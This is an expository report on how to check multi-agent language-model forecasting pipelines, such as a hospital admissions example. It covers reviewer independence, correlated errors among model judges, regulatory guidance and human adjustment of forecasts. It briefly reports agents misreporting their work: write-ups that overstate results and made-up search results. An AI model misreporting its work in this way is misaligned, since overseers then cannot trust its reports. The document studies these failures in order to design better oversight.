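| An agent with a different language model | The first agent's output | Also some mistakes typical of the first model | Only if the pipeline waits for its verdict |
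| A deterministic test | Whatever data the programmer supplies | Anything with an exact rule, such as changed values or the use of later data | Yes, automatically |
| An outside evaluator | The forecasts and, later, the outcomes | Poor accuracy from any cause | No, because its verdict comes too late |

If the agent that capped the counts checks its own work, its reason for capping them is still in its working record, and it will probably accept that reason again. A second agent might reject the reason, but if it receives only the cleaned series, it can't see that the counts were capped. A deterministic test would report the four changed months every time, but it couldn't determine whether the change was right. The outside evaluator would discover the mistake a month later, when 1,300 patients had arrived.

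Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, point out that agents work best in fields such as software, where a program can verify the output and errors surface quickly. In forecasting, a program can check within seconds how an agent handled the data, but nobody can check the forecast itself until the period it covers is over.

### Four parts of independence

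Independence has at least four parts, and a reviewer can have some without the others. People often call a reviewer independent because it is a separate agent, but this gives little information about which parts it has.

The first thing that makes a check independent is separate evidence. The reviewer should get the raw data, not a summary by the agent it is checking. In Ao and colleagues' scheduling experiment, a reviewer helped only when it could request the full records.

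A check is also more independent if the reviewer uses a different language model from the first agent, or no language model, because it is then less likely to repeat that agent's mistake.

Third, the reviewer should have no stake in the result. An analyst who spent a month on a model would like it to pass, and an agent's instructions can create the same bias. If a team tells one agent both to review the forecast and to deliver it by six o'clock, the agent fails at the second task if it rejects the forecast.

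The last part is authority to refuse, meaning the pipeline cannot continue without the reviewer's approval. TimeSeriesScientist's Reporter lacks this authority, and in the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, flagging a problem was not enough to solve it.

A different language model that reads only the cleaned series has the second part of independence but not the first, so it would miss the capped months. A ten-line program that compares the cleaned series with the original has the first three parts, and also the fourth if the team makes it a gate. The cheapest checker in the table is therefore often the most independent, though it can't answer questions that need judgement.

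### When two reviewers miss the same error

Suppose each of two reviewers misses a share $m$ of errors. Let $X_1$ be 1 if the first reviewer misses a given error and 0 if not, and define $X_2$ in the same way for the second. The chance that both miss it is the average of $X_1X_2$, which equals the product of the two averages plus their covariance. The product is $m^2$. Each variable has variance $m(1-m)$, so with an error correlation of $\rho$ the covariance is $\rho\,m(1-m)$, and

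$$P(\text{both miss})=m^2+\rho\,m(1-m)$$

Two reviewers that each miss 30% of errors:
Correlation 0: 0.3² = 9%.
Correlation 0.6: 0.3² + 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 21.6%.

Dividing by $m$ gives the chance that the second reviewer misses an error that the first has already missed. This shows more directly what the second reviewer contributes:

| Error correlation | Both miss | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches |
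|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 70% |
| 0.2 | 13% | 56% |
| 0.4 | 17% | 42% |
| 0.6 | 22% | 28% |
| 0.8 | 26% | 14% |

If the correlation is 0.6, a reviewer that catches 70% of errors when working alone catches only 28% of the errors that matter here.

### How often language models err together

Most of the measurements come from research on language models as judges, which choose the better of two answers or decide whether an answer is correct. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers in which the better one was known. Each judge was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. For a miss rate of 8% and a correlation of 0.56, the formula gives a similar ratio, with both judges missing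 4.8% of the time, or 7.4 times the 0.64% expected from independent judges.

Using a second reviewer from another company did not make errors much more independent. Among six leading models, the average error correlation was 0.42 for pairs from different companies and 0.40 for pairs of Google's Gemini models. The correlation was only 0.07 between a leading model and a small one with freely downloadable weights, such as Llama 3.1 8B.

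The leading models were wrong on about 11% of the pairs and the small ones on about 34%. If two reviewers have miss rates $m_1$ and $m_2$, and their misses have correlation $\rho$, the rate at which both miss the same error is $m_1m_2+\rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}$.

Two leading models from different companies: 5.3%.
One leading model and one small model: 4.8%.

The small model makes three times as many mistakes but is still at least as useful in the role of second reader, because its mistakes are different. However, it will also object to a lot of good work. The advantage of making different mistakes does not always carry over to a majority vote. On these pairs, GPT, Claude and Grok voting together were right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for a mixed panel of eleven models. On a second set of pairs, about the safety of answers, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3% against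 68.0%.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports a similar result with somewhat older models. Nine judges from seven model families decided whether one sentence follows from another. Their average error correlation was 0.39, which made the panel worth about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never all agree on a wrong answer. The best single judge did about as well as the panel on one dataset and better on two others.

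Some of Kohli's "errors" are debatable, because the right answer was whatever most of 100 people chose, and the sentences often divide readers. But models' errors are also correlated on questions with clear answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. If that pattern holds, newer models will miss fewer errors, but a second model will be more likely to miss the same ones as the first.

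None of these studies tested whether a model could find mistakes in a forecasting pipeline, so a hospital shouldn't rely on the formula's result using 0.56. It can measure its own figure by planting known errors. Suppose it plants 100 errors and each reviewer misses 30, including 20 that both miss.

Correlation = (0.20 − 0.09) / 0.21 = 0.52.

The planted errors should include the most harmful kinds, such as an erased level shift, because a group of reviewers can fail together even when the average correlation is low. Hossain and colleagues looked at 319 pairs on which the majority of their ten smaller judges was wrong. Leaving out one group of judges with similar errors corrected the majority in 104 of those pairs.

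### Reviewers that favour work like their own

A language model may also be too lenient towards its own output. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did. Hiding which model wrote each answer removed only about 8% of the bias. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested judges that read both images and text and reports some self-preference in all of them, although GPT-4o's was relatively low. Qwen models also favoured other Qwen models in nine of twelve pairings.

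A judge can appear to favour other models just because it shares their mistakes, even if it doesn't recognise its own style. Kim, Garg and colleagues had each judge grade other models' answers against its own. A judge whose own answer was wrong marked the same wrong answer as correct. The judges therefore overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated stronger ones.

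Evidence that model judges favour their own answers is mixed. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) finds that models share a preference for model-written text, with no detectable extra preference for a judge's own model. A judge may also favour its own answer because that answer is better, which is hard to distinguish from bias. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes studies that use tasks with verifiable answers to tell the two apart.

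The two accounts lead to slightly different precautions. If a model rates its own work too highly, the reviewer should run on a different model. If all models overrate fluent model-written prose, switching models won't help, and the reviewer should see as little of that prose as possible. A team can take both precautions by giving a different model the data and the code but not the written explanation.

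### Why an agent's own report is weak evidence

A more basic reason to withhold the explanation is that it may be wrong. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, October 2026) describes how two models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups overstated these results.

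An agent writes its report from its own working record, so the report will repeat anything the agent misunderstood during the work. The hospital's analysis agent would write that it had corrected four outliers, which would be an accurate description of its actions. An agent can also report a check it never did just as easily as a real one, as with the made-up search results that Wang and colleagues found.

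The validation score in the selection agent's report will probably also include some selection error, even if every word of the report is honest.

A reviewer should treat the report as a list of claims to test. If the selection agent reports an MAE of 6.6 after 40 trials with no leakage, the reviewer can use a program to refit the winning model from the original file, count the trials in the log, and replace the later data with meaningless values to see whether the forecast changes.

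### What bank regulators ask of a validator

In 2011, US bank regulators issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, that advised banks to have models validated by people who did not build or use them and had no stake in whether the models passed.

The Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the old text's central idea of "effective challenge", which is critical analysis of a model by people with relevant expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get changes made.

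Independence and standing correspond roughly to the last two of the four parts, no stake and authority to refuse. The definition doesn't include separate evidence, but the regulators tell banks to consider what happens when several models rely on the same data or assumptions. They also add expertise, which matters for agents too, because a reviewer that can't recognise a level shift is no use even if it has the raw data and the power to refuse.

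The new guidance is less strict than the old about who checks a model. According to the regulators, the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review, not on the bank's organisational structure. That is sensible up to a point, since a separate department can also approve a model without proper scrutiny. But rigour is harder for outsiders to verify than a reporting line, and a bank that wants to save money could read the sentence as permission to merge its development and validation teams. The guidance is not enforceable in any case, and supervisors will not criticise a bank solely for departing from it. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

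The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, which a footnote describes as new and changing quickly, and leaves banks to choose suitable controls for them. Ordinary statistical models remain covered, so if a bank ran the hospital's pipeline, the guidance would apply to the ARIMA model but not to the agent that chose it. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that introduced the change, also announced a planned request for information about banks' use of such AI systems.

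In November the OCC (2026) issued a framework for its own examiners that addresses AI agents. Its title is *Super Intelligence*, the term the OCC now uses for artificial intelligence. The framework suggests that uses with more serious consequences may call for more independent validation, and that banks can classify risk by those consequences instead of by how advanced the technology is. A simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated one that only drafts documents. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, notes that the framework creates no new requirements for banks. The framework therefore doesn't require a bank to have an AI agent's work checked independently.

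### One team of agents builds, another validates

*Agentic AI Systems Applied to tasks in Financial Services* (Okpala, Golgoon and Kannan, 2025) describes two teams of agents at the card company Discover that copy banks' division of labour between building and validating models. The building team of eight extracts, explores and prepares the data, chooses, tunes, trains and evaluates a model, documents it and judges the work. The validating team of six checks the documentation against a modelling guide, refits the model, examines its assumptions and tests it on distorted data. It also has its own judge and writer.

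The two teams are not fully separate, because both use GPT-3.5 Turbo for most of the coding and DeepSeek-R1 for judging. The second judge is a copy of the first with added expertise in risk management. The agent that refits the model gets the model's name and settings from the builders. If it reproduces the builders' score, the score was not invented, but the scores would also match if both teams used data with the same leak. Testing the model on the distorted data is a better check, because it covers conditions that the builders did not test.

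Each judge sends feedback to a human expert, who directs both teams, but neither judge can stop the work. The expert has the authority to refuse it, but is also responsible for getting the model built.

Okpala and colleagues ran the teams on three kinds of credit data, including 284,807 card transactions, a small number of them fraudulent. These worked examples show that agents can carry out the steps of a validation, but not how much safer the second team makes the first. To measure that, someone would have to plant errors in the builders' work, count how many the validating team finds, and compare that with the number found by a single agent with the same budget and the number found by a short list of deterministic tests. The data are also not time series, so they hardly raise the hardest problem in checking a forecast, which is whether each figure was available on the day the forecast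 was made.

### Scoring by an outside body

Forecast hubs come closest to providing a check that nobody on the team can influence. In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention supports one for influenza and one for COVID-19. Teams submit forecasts of hospital admissions every week, before the outcomes exist. The organisers score each team's forecasts against the figures hospitals later report, and compare the results with those of a simple benchmark forecast and an ensemble that combines the teams' forecasts.

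The hubs ask for ranges as well as single figures. For a range from $l$ to $u$ that should contain the outcome $y$ with probability $1-\alpha$, the interval score is

$$\mathrm{IS}_\alpha=(u-l)+\frac{2}{\alpha}\max(l-y,\,0)+\frac{2}{\alpha}\max(y-u,\,0)$$

The first term penalises a wide range, and the other two penalise an outcome outside it. A lower score is better. In the invented example, the combination agent gave a 90% range of 970 to 1,090 patients, and about 1,300 arrived.

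Range given: 120 + 20 × 210 = 4,320.
A range of 950 to 1,350: 400.

The hubs' weighted interval score averages this over several ranges and adds the error of the median forecast. An agent that becomes more confident because similar models agree will soon score poorly.

In *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025), Aygün and colleagues at Google reported that a language model had written and repeatedly revised programs to forecast COVID-19 admissions. On the hub's data, fourteen of these programs scored better than the hub's ensemble, which is usually hard to beat. However, the comparison was retrospective. A search over past seasons leaves room for selection error and leakage, even when researchers are careful. A live season leaves very little, because the admissions being forecast haven't happened yet and can't be in the model's training data.

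A hub has separate evidence, scores forecasts by formula and has no stake in any one team. But it has no authority to stop Monday's forecast or a team with a bad score. A hospital would also need months of scores to tell whether poor results came from the pipeline or from a bad winter.

Hubs for states and regions won't score one hospital's nursing forecast, but the hospital can arrange its own outside scoring. Before the day begins, the pipeline sends each forecast, with a time stamp, to someone outside the forecasting team, such as someone in the finance office. That person later adds the outcomes and the error of a benchmark forecast. A spreadsheet is enough for this. ForecastBench and Metaculus already do this for forecasts of events.

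### False alarms and delay

Reviewers also stop forecasts that were fine. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 forecasts contain a serious error. A reviewer catches 70% of these and wrongly objects to 10% of the rest. A second reviewer is equally good, and the pipeline can stop when either one objects or only when both do:

| Arrangement | Errors caught, out of 50 | False alarms, out of 950 |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 35 | 95 |
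| Two with correlation 0.6, either can stop | 39 | 129 |
| Two with correlation 0.6, both must object | 31 | 61 |
| Two independent, either can stop | 46 | 181 |

Even with one reviewer, almost three in four alarms are false. Staff who learn this will start to dismiss alarms without investigating them, and the reviewer will then have formal authority but no real influence.

The last row also shows that an independent second reviewer catches more of the remaining errors but adds more false alarms, because its false alarms fall on different forecasts from the first reviewer's. If the correlation is the same for misses and for false alarms, it reduces the extra catches and the extra false alarms by the same factor, $1-\rho$. In this example, the second reviewer adds about eight false alarms for every extra error it catches, whatever the correlation. It is worth having if a missed error does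 more harm than eight false alarms. That seems likely for a forecast that decides whether to close a ward, but not for one that sets next week's order of printer paper.

Deterministic tests do better here because a programmer can set the threshold. A rule that stops the pipeline when cleaning changes three or more consecutive recent values by over 10% would have caught the capped months and would otherwise fire fairly rarely. If the rule applied to any changed value, it would fire constantly.

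Even a correct alarm can cause problems if resolving it delays the forecast. The rota manager needs a forecast by six in the morning, and a reviewer who has to phone the neighbouring hospital may not get an answer until noon. The pipeline therefore needs a fallback for every gate, usually the benchmark forecast or the last approved model, with a warning attached. The bank regulators similarly allow a bank with an urgent business need to use a model before validation is complete, provided it tells users about the model's limitations and considers controls such as limits on the model's use.

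### Who checks whom

The hospital's three agents should not be each other's main reviewers, because they usually run on the same language model and each starts from the previous one's output. The selection agent can still question the description it receives as part of its own job, but this should not count as an independent check.

When a check needs judgement, the reviewer should have different instructions from the agent it reviews. The team can tell the reviewer to look for errors and score it on how many planted errors it finds. The score should also penalise false alarms, because otherwise the reviewer could get a perfect score by objecting to everything.

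| Work to check | Main checker | What the checker gets | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis agent's cleaned series | A program, then an agent on a different language model with access to local news | Original and cleaned counts side by side | Hold the series, or pass on both versions if nobody can settle the matter in time |
| Selection agent's chosen models | The locked evaluator and a test for later data | Original counts, code and the complete log, without the agent's report | Refuse a model and use the benchmark forecast |
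| Combination agent's weights and range | A program | The individual forecasts and the combination's past errors | Restore equal weights or widen the range |
| Issued forecasts | Someone outside the team, or a forecast hub where one exists | Time-stamped forecasts and later outcomes | Call for a review of the pipeline, but not stop that day's forecast |
| The reviewers themselves | The forecasting team | Results on planted errors, including false alarms | Replace a reviewer that misses the same errors as another |

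## Whether people improve automated forecasts and model choices

A forecast that passes every automatic check usually still goes to a person, such as the hospital's rota manager. She might change Monday's figure, choose a different model, or add information that the pipeline lacks, such as that nurses are about to strike. People are better at some of these tasks than at others. Most of the evidence concerns changes to the figure, and much of it comes from companies that forecast sales.

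### Changing the number

Researchers call a person's change to a model's forecast a judgmental adjustment. In the best-known field study, *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) collected more than 60,000 company forecasts. People's changes improved accuracy on average in three of the four companies. Large changes tended to help more than small ones, and reductions helped more often than increases.

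An earlier version of the study, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), gives the detailed figures. Three of the companies made medicines, food and household products, and the fourth was a retailer. Software forecast the sales of each product, monthly at the manufacturers and weekly at the retailer. Staff from sales, marketing and other departments then met to discuss promotions, the weather and stock levels, and agreed on a final figure. The researchers compared both forecasts with actual sales:

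| Forecasts that people changed | Software's MAPE | Final MAPE | Software's median error | Final median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 29.1% | 39.6% | 20.2% | 17.6% |
| Manufacturers, lowered | 46.9% | 26.6% | 20.7% | 15.7% |
| Retailer, raised | 32.1% | 64.9% | 21.2% | 43.2% |
| Retailer, lowered | 40.9% | 28.5% | 25.0% | 20.9% |

When the manufacturers raised a forecast, the median error fell but the average error rose, because a few increases were far too large. MAPE overstates this rise because it favours low forecasts. But people also chose the wrong direction more often when they raised forecasts than when they lowered them. Sales were below the software's forecast after 34% of the manufacturers' increases and 51% of the retailer's. Sales were above it after 28% of the manufacturers' reductions and 21% of the retailer's.

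In *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, Fildes and Goodwin (2007) report that the manufacturers' changes lowered MAPE by 3.6 percentage points overall. They add that the gain would have been over 20 points if the companies had banned increases. That second figure seems to describe only the forecasts that people lowered. Across all the changed forecasts, the table implies a smaller gain:

People's changes to 7,405 automated forecasts improved accuracy on average, but the improvement came from the forecasts they lowered. Mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) fell by 20.3 percentage points for the 3,392 forecasts they lowered and rose by 10.5 points for the 4,013 they raised. Across all 7,405 forecasts, MAPE fell by an average of 3.6 points. It would have fallen by 9.3 points if people had made only the reductions and left the other forecasts unchanged.

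The retailer's results look very poor partly because its staff were often estimating how much to stock, not how much would sell. If the software forecast sales of 500 units, they might enter 550, a sensible amount to stock, so that the shop was unlikely to run out. *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting* (Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov, 2024) studied this habit in an experiment with 313 people, most of them experienced forecasters. Participants were more likely to forecast too high during promotions if they had a high target for keeping products in stock. Earlier experiments had found that such targets influence people even when they are told to forecast the most likely demand.

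A rota manager who raises a forecast of 52 admissions to 60 because she fears being short of nurses is making the same mistake. She should leave the forecast at 52 and roster enough nurses for 60. Otherwise, someone may add a safety margin to a figure that already contains one.

### How much of a person's change to use

A change can contain useful information and still be too large. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, give a formula for how far to move an existing forecast towards a second opinion. They apply it to language models, but it also works for a person's opinion. Let $e$ be the error of the existing forecast (forecast minus outcome) and $d$ the change the person proposes. If the pipeline uses a share $\lambda$ of the change, the mean squared error is

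$$\mathrm{E}[(e+\lambda d)^2]=\mathrm{E}[e^2]+2\lambda\,\mathrm{E}[de]+\lambda^2\,\mathrm{E}[d^2]$$

The best share, and the reduction in mean squared error that it brings, are

$$\lambda^*=-\frac{\mathrm{E}[de]}{\mathrm{E}[d^2]},\qquad \text{gain}=\frac{\mathrm{E}[de]^2}{\mathrm{E}[d^2]}$$

Changes to forecasts help if they tend to go in the opposite direction to the existing errors. Suppose the pipeline's errors on four forecasts were −8, +4, +8 and +4 patients, and the manager changed those forecasts by +10, +10, −10 and −10. She moved three of the four in the right direction.

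Suppose an automated forecast has a mean squared error of 40, and a reviewer's changes raise it to 60. Applying only 40% of each of her changes, the best share in this case, would lower the error to 24.

Her changes make the forecasts worse when the pipeline applies them in full, but much better when it applies less than half of each one. The pipeline has to estimate the best share from her past record, since nobody knows these errors in advance.

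Fildes and colleagues tested a similar correction on the companies' data. They used earlier forecasts to estimate how much weight to give the software's figure and people's changes to it, with separate weights for increases and reductions. They then applied those weights to later forecasts.

| Later forecasts | Software's MAPE | After people's changes | After the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 32.3% | 42.5% | 32.9% |
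| Manufacturers, lowered | 52.6% | 29.8% | 28.6% |
| Retailer, raised | 30.3% | 47.7% | 27.4% |
| Retailer, lowered | 35.2% | 23.6% | 18.9% |

The correction removed most of the harm from the manufacturers' increases, but the corrected forecasts were still no better than the software's on this measure. The correction made the retailer's increases useful, which suggests that its staff knew something about future sales even though their figures were far too high.

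Accuracy didn't improve reliably when the researchers tried a simpler rule and cancelled the smaller half of the changes, even though people often make small changes for weak reasons. Most of the damage came from large, mistaken increases, and many of the small reductions were in the right direction.

*Investigating the added value of integrating human judgement* also supports learning from people's changes rather than restricting them. A model that used these changes improved accuracy in every scenario and led to more profitable stock decisions than a restrictive approach.

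The latest large analysis, *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025), combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. People's changes to the automated forecasts typically improved accuracy for only just over half of the products. There was little evidence that people made good use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and they often seemed to respond to irrelevant cues. Correcting for people's bias still improved the forecasts.

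### Choosing among models

People may be more useful when they choose a model and let it calculate the forecast. Petropoulos, Kourentzes and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Judgmental Selection of Forecasting Models* with 693 people, including 90 practitioners, and 32 monthly series. Participants chose among four versions of exponential smoothing, with or without a trend and with or without a seasonal pattern. About half picked a model from a list after looking at charts of the models' forecasts. The others ticked boxes to say whether they saw a trend or a seasonal pattern, and the program chose the matching model.

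The researchers compared these choices with those of a standard algorithm that rewards a close fit to past data and penalises complexity. They selected the series so that the algorithm chose the best model for half of them. In a larger collection, it had chosen the best model for only 36% of series, so the test slightly favoured the algorithm.

People chose the worst of the four models less often than the algorithm did. The algorithm chose a model with a trend for only 22% of the series, although such a model was best for 44%. People chose one about half the time. Petropoulos and colleagues had expected people to reject forecasts that looked unreasonable, whereas the algorithm selected models only by how well they fit past data.

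The accuracy results depend on the measure. The scaled error, MASE, here uses the typical month-to-month change as its scale:

| Method | MAPE | MASE |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 24.5% | 1.104 |
| Algorithm | 24.6% | 0.971 |
| One person choosing from a list | 23.5% | 1.031 |
| One person identifying patterns | 23.3% | 0.982 |
| Average of the algorithm's and one person's choices | 22.9% | 0.930 |
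| Average of the algorithm's two best models | 23.1% | 0.921 |
| Equal-weight average of all four models | 22.0% | 0.985 |
| Five people identifying patterns | 21.7% | 0.903 |

In the last row, each person votes for one model, and each model's weight in the combined forecast is its share of the votes. If three people choose a seasonal model and two choose one with a trend, the seasonal model gets a weight of 60% and the trend model gets 40%.

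Groups of five did best on both MAPE and MASE. Without any human help, a simple average of all four models was almost as good on MAPE, and an average of the algorithm's top two models was almost as good on MASE. Neither average did well on both measures, so people seem to have improved accuracy, though by less than a comparison with the algorithm alone would suggest.

Practitioners were generally no better than students, and differences between individuals explained very little of the variation in accuracy. How people chose a model mattered more. Asking a manager whether a series has a weekly pattern may therefore be more useful than asking them to choose between ARIMA and boosted trees.

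The experiment took each person about 30 minutes, or roughly one minute per series. At that speed, reviewing each of the retailer's 26,000 weekly forecasts once would take more than 400 hours. Petropoulos and colleagues recommend using groups only for products that are both important and hard to forecast. A hospital with a handful of series could ask several people to review all of them. The study didn't test whether people can improve on a language-model agent's choices. Such an agent can also look at charts and reject an implausible forecast.

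### Losing trust after a visible mistake

People can also make forecasts worse by refusing to use a good model. *Algorithm Aversion*, by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), describes five experiments in which people chose between a statistical model's forecasts and a person's. In three, participants used facts from business students' applications to predict how well the students had done. In the other two, they ranked US states by number of airline passengers.

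Some participants first saw how accurate the model's practice forecasts were, some saw how accurate a person's were, and others saw both or neither. They then chose whether the model's or the person's forecasts would determine their bonus. People's errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's in forecasts about students and 90% to 97% larger in those about airline passengers.

Seeing the model's results made people less likely to choose it, even though 83% of the 741 participants who saw both the model's results and the human results saw the model do better. In the first experiment, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen no results and 2.63 among those who had seen both sets. Confidence in their own forecasts averaged about 2.7 in both groups.

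Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), however, report in *Algorithm appreciation* that people prefer algorithmic to human judgement. They also point out that researchers often cite the 2015 paper as evidence about the use of algorithms in general, although it studied how people respond after seeing an algorithm make a mistake. A rota manager may trust a new pipeline at first and stop using it after one bad forecast, even if her own would have been worse.

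One remedy is to give people some control over the forecasts. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people will use an algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. A hospital could let the manager change a forecast by up to two patients without giving a reason. Changes that small can do little harm, and being allowed to make them may stop her from ignoring the forecast.

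### Working with an AI forecaster

The best AI systems now roughly match top human forecasters on event questions, so most reviewers are probably less accurate than the system they review. Reviewers can still improve the system's forecasts if they make different mistakes than it does.

Tiwari and colleagues tested the reverse case, whether a weaker language model can improve a better forecast. They used 4,974 event questions that already had a forecast from a market, a group of people or a statistical model. The best of four language models had a Brier score about 25% worse than these forecasts. Combining the models' forecasts with the existing ones improved the score by 3.35% (95% confidence interval 1.80% to 4.90%). This supports the idea that a less accurate person could improve an AI forecast, but the study didn't test that.

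Combining forecasts improved the Brier score by 0.00153 when the language model had not seen the existing forecast, but by only 0.00072 when it had, probably because the model then stayed closer to that forecast. For the same reason, a human reviewer should write down her own probability before seeing the system's.

Alur and colleagues improved their system by adding a market price, which suggests that people's judgement can help a strong AI forecaster. But a market price combines many traders' opinions, so this result provides little evidence about whether one manager's review would improve a forecast.

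Individual reviewers may simply accept what the system gives them. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system without checking it properly. The nearest direct evidence in forecasting is a pilot study by Ming (2026), *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*. Teams of three worked on real Polymarket questions, some with a language model and some without, and each person gave their own probability. Ming then sorted the people with AI access by how they had used it:

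| How people worked | People | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| Used AI to check an earlier guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| Adopted the AI's answer with little extra thought | 24 | 0.104 |
| Reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 0.038 |
| AI alone, average of four models | – | 0.055 |
| Market price | – | 0.035 |

The people who used AI to check a guess scored worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time. They must have been confident and wrong on many questions. Ming's notes suggest that the AI reinforced their reasoning when it should have challenged it. A manager who asks an agent "Does 60 look right?" could get the same false reassurance.

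People who reasoned back and forth with the AI explored what could make the forecast wrong and let the model handle the data. Their forecasts scored better than those of any of the four models alone, but on average slightly worse than the market's. These people also scored higher on curiosity, intellectual humility and the ability to see other points of view.

These results are very uncertain. Ming sorted people into groups after seeing how they worked, so better forecasters may simply have worked differently. The people in each team also influenced each other, so nine people may provide only as much evidence as three teams. Ming doesn't explain why people who mostly adopted the AI's answers did worse than the AI, even though copying the answers exactly should have given them about the same score. Ming presents the study as preliminary and is preparing a larger one.

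In a side experiment, 30 people used a model that replied with questions instead of answers. The share who reasoned back and forth rose from 21% to 30%, but people who would otherwise have copied answers did no better than those without AI. Almost everyone rated their satisfaction with the model at about 1 or 2 out of 10.

Xu and colleagues describe a preregistered study in which people forecast more accurately with an AI assistant than alone, even when the assistant was overconfident. The study doesn't show whether a person can improve an AI's forecast, which is what a hospital that already has one needs to know.

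### Noticing that the situation has changed

A strike, a new admissions policy or a broken sensor can make past data a poor guide to the future, and a reviewer may know something important that isn't in the data. Fildes and colleagues review experiments suggesting that adjusting a forecast usually helps when people have reliable information about a specific event, such as a sales promotion. Without such information, people often see patterns in random variation and make the forecast worse.

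At the companies, larger changes to a forecast were more likely to be in the right direction, presumably because people make large changes only when they have a good reason. At the manufacturers, 74% of the larger increases were in the right direction, compared with 55% of the smaller ones. Changes in the same direction as the latest movement in sales cut the median error by 6.1 percentage points after a rise and 12.1 after a fall, while changes in the opposite direction made little difference. The researchers suspect that when a change matched the latest movement, the event that prompted it had often already begun to affect sales.

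People are worse at detecting a change from the numbers alone. In a 2011 experiment by Kremer and colleagues, people forecasting demand overreacted to recent errors when demand was stable and underreacted when it was shifting. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) repeated the experiment with language models, including GPT-4, and all of them reacted less than people did. Such an agent might avoid false alarms but take even longer than a person to adjust when admissions move to a new level.

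The best question for a reviewer is therefore "Do you know of anything that would make next week different?" rather than "Does this look right?" In the invented hospital example, someone who knew that the neighbouring emergency department had closed could have immediately explained the jump to 1,300.

Agents may also take over some of the adjustments that people make to forecasts. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that revises a statistical forecast through a limited set of actions, each backed by evidence. People have the greatest advantage when the information isn't written down anywhere, such as when a nurse notices that a machine is counting some patients twice.

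None of the field data measures how often reviewers catch a strike or a broken sensor, because the companies rarely recorded why people made changes. Three of the four companies had software with a place for notes, but the forecasters couldn't use those notes to explain past changes when the researchers asked.

### The case against routine review

Sceptics have good reason to doubt that a person should look at every forecast. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a review of 136 studies of human health and behaviour that found algorithms were about 10% more accurate than people on average. People who are given an accurate forecast to start from may still make it less accurate if they change it without good reason.

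Staff change automated forecasts very often. At the food manufacturer, they changed 91% of the software's forecasts. The pharmaceutical company held 17 review meetings a month, which took about 80 hours of staff time. Fildes and Goodwin think some people made tiny changes just to show that they were doing their job. Forecasters also found an explanation for almost every rise and fall in sales, including random ones, which made them too confident.

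Reviewers' interests can also distort their judgement. Sales staff may be too optimistic about their own promotions, and a hospital manager who wants a bigger budget has a reason to raise the forecast. Showing people the results of their changes doesn't always help. In a 1995 experiment by Lim and O'Connor, participants kept making changes even though a display showed that these were reducing accuracy and costing them money.

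Approval can also become a formality. A consultant told Fildes and Goodwin that people in review meetings tend to change more of the forecasts they discuss early on, then get tired and let the rest through. This is only an anecdote, but a reviewer with 200 forecasts to approve by noon is unlikely to study the last one as carefully as the first, and the pipeline's records would show both as approved.

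Even the successful changes in the company study may have helped partly because the software's forecasts were poor. For the forecasts that people lowered at the retailer, their changes reduced the MAPE from 40.9% to 28.5%, but repeating the last value would have reduced it to 24.5%.

### What people can add

The manufacturers' reductions to the software's forecasts are the best evidence for keeping people involved. They cut the MAPE from 46.9% to 26.6%, whereas using the latest sales figure as the forecast would have given 41.4%. The staff apparently knew about coming falls in demand that neither the software's forecasts nor the latest sales figure reflected.

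The reviewers also used software that had weak charts or none, and that kept no reliable record of whether their changes had helped. None of them was an expert in the statistics of forecasting or aware of the common biases in human judgement. Trained people with better tools may therefore do better. Fahimnia and colleagues cite several studies in which informed or trained people made useful changes. In one experiment they describe, giving people a statistical forecast that already included the effects of promotions nearly eliminated their bias and cut their random error by 20%.

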